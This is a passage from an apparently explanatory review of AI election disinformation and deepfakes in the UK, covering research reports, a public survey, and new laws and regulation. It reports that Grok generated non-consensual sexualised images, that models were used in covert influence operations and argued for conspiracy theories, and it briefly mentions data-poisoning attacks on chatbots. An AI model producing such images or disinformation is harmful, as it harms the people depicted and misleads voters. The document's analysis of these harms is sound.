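CETaS looked for such effects in real elections. Sam Stockwell, a research associate there, led its three reports on the 2024 elections. The first, published in May before the UK general election, found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. The second, which Stockwell wrote alone, identified 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the UK campaign, as IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports. Europarabct gives 11 such cases for the French and European Parliament elections combined.

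Stockwell, Hughes, Swatton, Zhang, Hall and Kieran wrote the third report, which covered the US presidential election. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), they found a moderate amount of viral AI disinformation, but far more than in earlier elections. They found that it had no measurable effect on the result.

In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee in January 2025, Stockwell gave two main reasons for the small effect. AI content was scarce compared with, for example, false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. But he found indirect harm. Some voters were unsure whether the material they saw was real, and one candidate received abuse after people wrongly concluded from an edited-looking profile picture that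 the candidate was fake. Similarly, in the humanness experiments, participants who accepted more AI text also rejected more human text.

The CETaS counts are reassuring about content that went viral and that someone identified as AI. They are less informative about the short posts and replies in DisElect, which would work by attracting no suspicion, so a thousand of them might never be counted. Still, evidence from the campaigns that investigators caught doesn't suggest that undetected ones succeeded. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of influence operations, whereas researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models covered five, and Tadepalli notes that none gained traction with real audiences. Some operators used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts.

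The threats have since changed. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes financial scams during election campaigns, attempts to reduce turnout, and data-poisoning attacks, in which someone plants false material for chatbots to pick up. The attempts to reduce turnout are closest to DisElect's voting prompts. Stockwell had also warned in his evidence to Parliament that local elections were at greater risk, because voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

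### Refusing requests or detecting campaigns

Williams and colleagues do not claim that models should refuse all the prompts in DisElect. People complain about MPs online every day, and a single request for such a complaint doesn't show whether the same user has asked for 500 more, each in a different voice. A model that refused all these requests would turn away many honest users, and one that refused mainly right-wing requests could lose the public's trust.

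They therefore thought looking for patterns of misuse was more promising. The company that runs a model can see all the requests from one account, and a social media platform can see when a group of accounts behaves as if one operator controls them. But if someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company sees the requests, so the platforms have to catch the campaign by themselves.

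Refusals can still help when a request is plainly harmful. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told several models to argue for conspiracy theories. Most did so effectively, but GPT-5.2 refused almost every time. Telling the other models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies. Neither safeguard would do much to stop an unremarkable post that agrees with a false news story, because the harm comes from the campaign around it.

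Williams and colleagues also called for the public to learn more about AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) offers some support for this in the case of persuasion. The third CETaS election report made a similar proposal. According to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*, the report recommended compulsory lessons in primary and secondary schools on deepfakes, checking content and how algorithms work. Such lessons would have to teach people to check claims with a reliable source, such as the council for a polling date, because the humanness experiments give little reason to think people could learn to recognise AI text by its style.

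## Surveying the UK public about deepfakes

*Behind the Deepfake* was about deepfakes in everyday life, unlike the humanness experiments. Sippy and colleagues asked people which deepfakes they remembered coming across, what they feared and what they wanted done about them. Sippy was the paper's corresponding author.

The team recruited its 1,403 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, a few weeks before the 2024 general election. Each received £1.05 for a questionnaire that took about seven minutes. The sample matched the UK population on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education or internet use. Over half (55.7%) had a degree-level qualification, and people who take online surveys for money probably spend more time online than most.

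### How many people had seen a harmful deepfake

Respondents said whether they had personally encountered each of six types of deepfake. About half had seen deepfakes of entertainers (50.2%) or ones made for fun or education (49.3%), and 34.1% had seen deepfakes of politicians. Fewer had encountered the harmful types, which were sexual deepfakes made without consent (18.8%), frauds such as a relative's cloned voice (9%), and other harmful deepfakes, such as a fake news reporter spreading health misinformation (15.8%).

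The paper's headline figure, that 15% of people report exposure to harmful deepfakes, is the mean of these three numbers (14.5%, rounded up). It is easy to misread as the share of people who had seen any harmful deepfake, which must be at least 18.8% and would be 43.6% if nobody had seen more than one type.

For political deepfakes, the team tried to correct for faulty memory. They listed six that had really circulated, including audio of Keir Starmer swearing at his staff and an image of Rishi Sunak pouring a sub-standard pint. They mixed in five placebos, which they had made up themselves, such as a video of David Cameron withdrawing support for Ukraine. Anyone who remembered a placebo was mistaken, so the placebos show how often people say yes to something they cannot have seen. On average, 9.1% of respondents recalled each real deepfake and 3.5% recalled each placebo. The difference,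 which the paper reports as 5.7%, is its estimate of true recall. (The rounded figures give 5.6%, so the team presumably subtracted before rounding.)

The method assumes that people are as likely to misremember a real deepfake as an invented one, which is doubtful because the real ones had been in the news. Someone who had only read about the fake audio of Sadiq Khan might believe they had heard it, and asking about invented deepfakes would not correct for that error. The 5.7% is an average per deepfake, so the share of people who had seen at least one of the six could be considerably higher.

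The survey had no placebos for sexual or fraudulent deepfakes. Self-reported exposure to these can be too low, because people don't count a deepfake that fooled them, or too high, because they may count a genuine video that looked odd. Only 17.4% of respondents thought they could spot a deepfake, and 66.1% were unsure. A test described in Which?'s *Ultra realistic deepfakes herald the next generation of scams* suggests that this uncertainty is reasonable. The consumer group showed 514 UK adults three videos each from a set of two real and two fake ones, and 70% got at least one wrong. That is still better than chance, as about 88% would have made a mistake by guessing.

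Research for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that 43% of people aged 16 and over had seen a deepfake in the previous six months, according to the online safety charity SWGfL. Of the adults who had seen one, 14% had seen sexual content, which is about 6% of all adults. This is well below the 18.8% that Sippy and colleagues found, but their survey set no time limit.

Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025) at Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales in April 2025 for the police's chief scientific adviser. Jacques (2025) reports in *New research reveals concerning public attitudes towards non-consensual, sexual deepfakes* that 67% had seen a deepfake or thought they might have. The campaign group CARE's *One in four unconcerned about non-consensual sexual deepfakes* (2025) gives 21% for sexual deepfakes. That is slightly higher than the 2024 figure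 if it is a share of everyone surveyed, but lower, at about 14% of everyone, if it is a share of those who had seen a deepfake. These surveys therefore can't show whether exposure has risen.

The figures for making deepfakes are also hard to compare. In 2024, 8.1% of respondents had created one, for any purpose, including harmless face swaps. Turner reports that almost one in six people in the 2025 survey had created one or would do so in future, so that figure combines behaviour with intention.

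### Men reported more exposure and women more fear

Men were significantly more likely than women to report seeing every type of deepfake except fraud. Younger people also reported more exposure. Ofcom found the same pattern when it asked UK adults about misinformation and deepfakes together.

In the paper's supplementary table, about 33% of women and 18% of men feared being the target of a sexual deepfake, so women were about 82% more likely to be fearful. These proportions don't support the paper's statement that women were "127.4% more likely" than men to have this fear.

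The larger number compares odds, because the team used logistic regression. The odds are the number of people who are fearful divided by the number who are not. They are 33 to 67, or about 0.50, for women and 18 to 82, or about 0.22, for men, so women's odds are about 123% higher. The regression probably also adjusted for age, which would explain the small remaining gap.

| Fear of being targeted by | Men | Women | "More likely", according to the paper | Increase in odds from raw figures | Increase in proportion |
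|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 18.2% | 33.2% | 127.4% | 123% | 82% |
| Deepfake fraud | 53.8% | 67.2% | 77.9% | 76% | 25% |
| Other harmful deepfakes | 45.3% | 54.8% | 47.7% | 46% | 21% |

The gender gap is real in all three rows, but for fraud it is much smaller than the paper's wording suggests.

Men may see more sexual deepfakes because they look at more pornography, while women have more to fear because they are the ones depicted. Sippy and colleagues cite a 2019 report by Ajder and colleagues, which found that 96% of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography and that these disproportionately targeted women. They also cite Flynn and colleagues (2022), whose 2019 survey of 6,109 people in the UK, Australia and New Zealand found that men reported higher overall rates of both experiencing and committing abuse through deepfakes and other altered images. *Behind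 the Deepfake* asked people whether they had seen deepfakes and whether they feared them, but not whether they had been depicted in one, so it cannot show whether men or women are targeted more.

### High concern and low exposure

Most respondents (90.4%) were very or somewhat concerned about the spread of deepfakes, and 87.4% were concerned about their effect on elections. Smaller shares feared being targeted themselves, 60.7% by deepfake fraud and 26.1% by sexual deepfakes.

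People can reasonably worry about a severe harm they have never seen, such as a house fire, so the gap between the 87.4% and the 5.7% who recalled a typical political deepfake doesn't show that the public had panicked. The greatest concern was that deepfakes would add to child sexual abuse material (94.3%), which is serious even though most people will never come across it. Exposure is also a poor measure of harm to victims, since a sexual deepfake that circulates in one school can harm its victim even if it has only thirty viewers.

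The answers also don't prove that the concern is justified. The questionnaire listed eight possible consequences, all of them bad, and respondents rated how concerned they were about each. Nearly everyone was concerned about nearly all of them, which suggests that many would have expressed concern about another harm if it had been listed. Respondents did not have to rank deepfakes against other problems, and they answered the questions about fear before those about exposure. Judging whether a particular concern is misplaced requires evidence about that harm. Some evidence exists for elections, where the CETaS reports on the 2024 votes found little sign that deepfakes changed results.

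### What respondents wanted and what the authors recommended

Respondents could choose as many remedies as they liked from two lists, one for platforms and one for everybody else. Only 0.3% thought platforms should do nothing. The most popular choices were:

- banning or suspending users who spread harmful deepfakes (87.3%)
- making it easier to report deepfakes and have them removed (82.4%)
- warning labels or watermarks (76.6%)
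- strict laws against creating and distributing harmful deepfakes (72.1%)
- bans on platforms that host harmful deepfakes (71.8%)
- more education in schools (69.3%)
- more training for police who investigate non-consensual deepfakes (69.1%)

The paper's main text describes the first option as a ban on users who "create" harmful deepfakes, but the option itself refers to users who "distribute" them. The difference matters because a platform can see what its users post but often can't tell who made it.

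The survey presented the options without their drawbacks. A ban on platforms that host harmful deepfakes had the support of 71.8% of respondents, but if taken literally it could close most large social networks, and it is unlikely that so many people want that. Respondents also wanted platforms to act on deepfakes, but only 14.1% trusted them to detect deepfakes reliably, compared with 54.4% for fact-checking organisations. Ofcom research reported by IBC, a media industry outlet, found a similar problem with AI labels, which 85% of adults supported but only 34% had ever seen.

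Sippy and her co-authors made recommendations that partly match these choices. They wanted easier removal of deepfakes to become an established civil remedy, because some victims would rather not go through a criminal case. Their data give this some support, since 52.1% of respondents would report a suspected deepfake to the platform and 7.8% to the police. They also argued that legislation had moved forward but enforcement needed much more work.

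Third, Sippy and her co-authors recommended media literacy. They thought people might need to be more sceptical, because about 70% of respondents trusted online audio and video at least somewhat. This is the weakest of the three arguments, since most of what people watch online may well be genuine, in which case trusting it "somewhat" is sensible. Respondents were also less keen on general media literacy campaigns (51.1%) than on lessons in schools.

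### The offence of creating an intimate deepfake

The paper praised the government for criminalising the creation of sexual deepfakes through an amendment to the Criminal Justice Bill, but that bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* created the offence in England and Wales a year later.

Under the Act, a person commits an offence by intentionally creating what looks like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state, if the adult does not consent and the creator does not reasonably believe that they do. Prosecutors need not prove a motive, such as a wish to cause distress. This meets campaigners' objection, which Sippy and colleagues had reported, that the earlier proposal demanded too much proof of intent. Asking for such an image is also an offence, even if nobody makes it or the person asked is abroad. A defendant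 can escape conviction by proving a reasonable excuse. The maximum prison sentence is currently six months.

The offence took effect on 6 February 2026, after the justice minister Alex Davies-Jones signed the necessary regulations (Davies-Jones, 2026, *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*). The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) attributes the timing of the announcement to public anger over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which people had used to undress others in photographs.

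The new law covers only a small part of what respondents called harmful. It applies to sexual deepfakes, the type that the fewest people feared for themselves, but not to a cloned voice or a fake speech by a politician. However, making a sexual image of an adult without sharing it had been legal, while fraud was already a crime regardless of the tools used. Public attitudes may also make the law harder to enforce. Desroches and colleagues found that around 25% of people either agreed that it was acceptable to view, make, share or sell sexual deepfakes without consent, or felt neutral about it.

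### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. Three days later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but continued its investigation, and its researchers planned to test X and Grok in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited findings by Reuters that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented.

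The case was still open in mid-October. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the regulator had narrowed the investigation to illegal content after X fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom had not reached a provisional finding and planned another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

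The investigation also exposed a gap in the law. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography services. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time may not fit any of these categories. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, where Grok's images spread, but not the creation of illegal images on xAI's separate Grok service. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into both companies.

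### Image generators and removal within 48 hours

Parliament responded in April with the Crime and Policing Act 2026. According to the government's factsheet, the Act allows ministers to bring unregulated chatbots under the Online Safety Act, but this power has no effect until a minister uses it.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also covers "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Since 29 June, section 99 has made it an offence to make or supply something for use as a generator of intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant had made or supplied it for that use. A developer has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it without the subject's consent. A general-purpose image model with weak safeguards is therefore a harder case than an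 app sold for undressing people.

The Act's rules on removal come closest to the authors' idea of a civil remedy. Platforms will have to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid report, as Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) sets out. The Act also makes the creation and request offences "priority offences", so platforms must try to prevent the images from appearing as well as remove them.

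Ofcom separately asked platforms to have measures against intimate images and explicit deepfakes in place by 30 September 2026, according to SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse*. Ofcom recommends hash matching, which it describes as turning a harmful image into a digital fingerprint and comparing new uploads with a database of such fingerprints. This can spare victims from reporting the same image repeatedly. It is much less effective against an abuser who generates a new image each time, because a new image has no fingerprint in the database until someone reports it.
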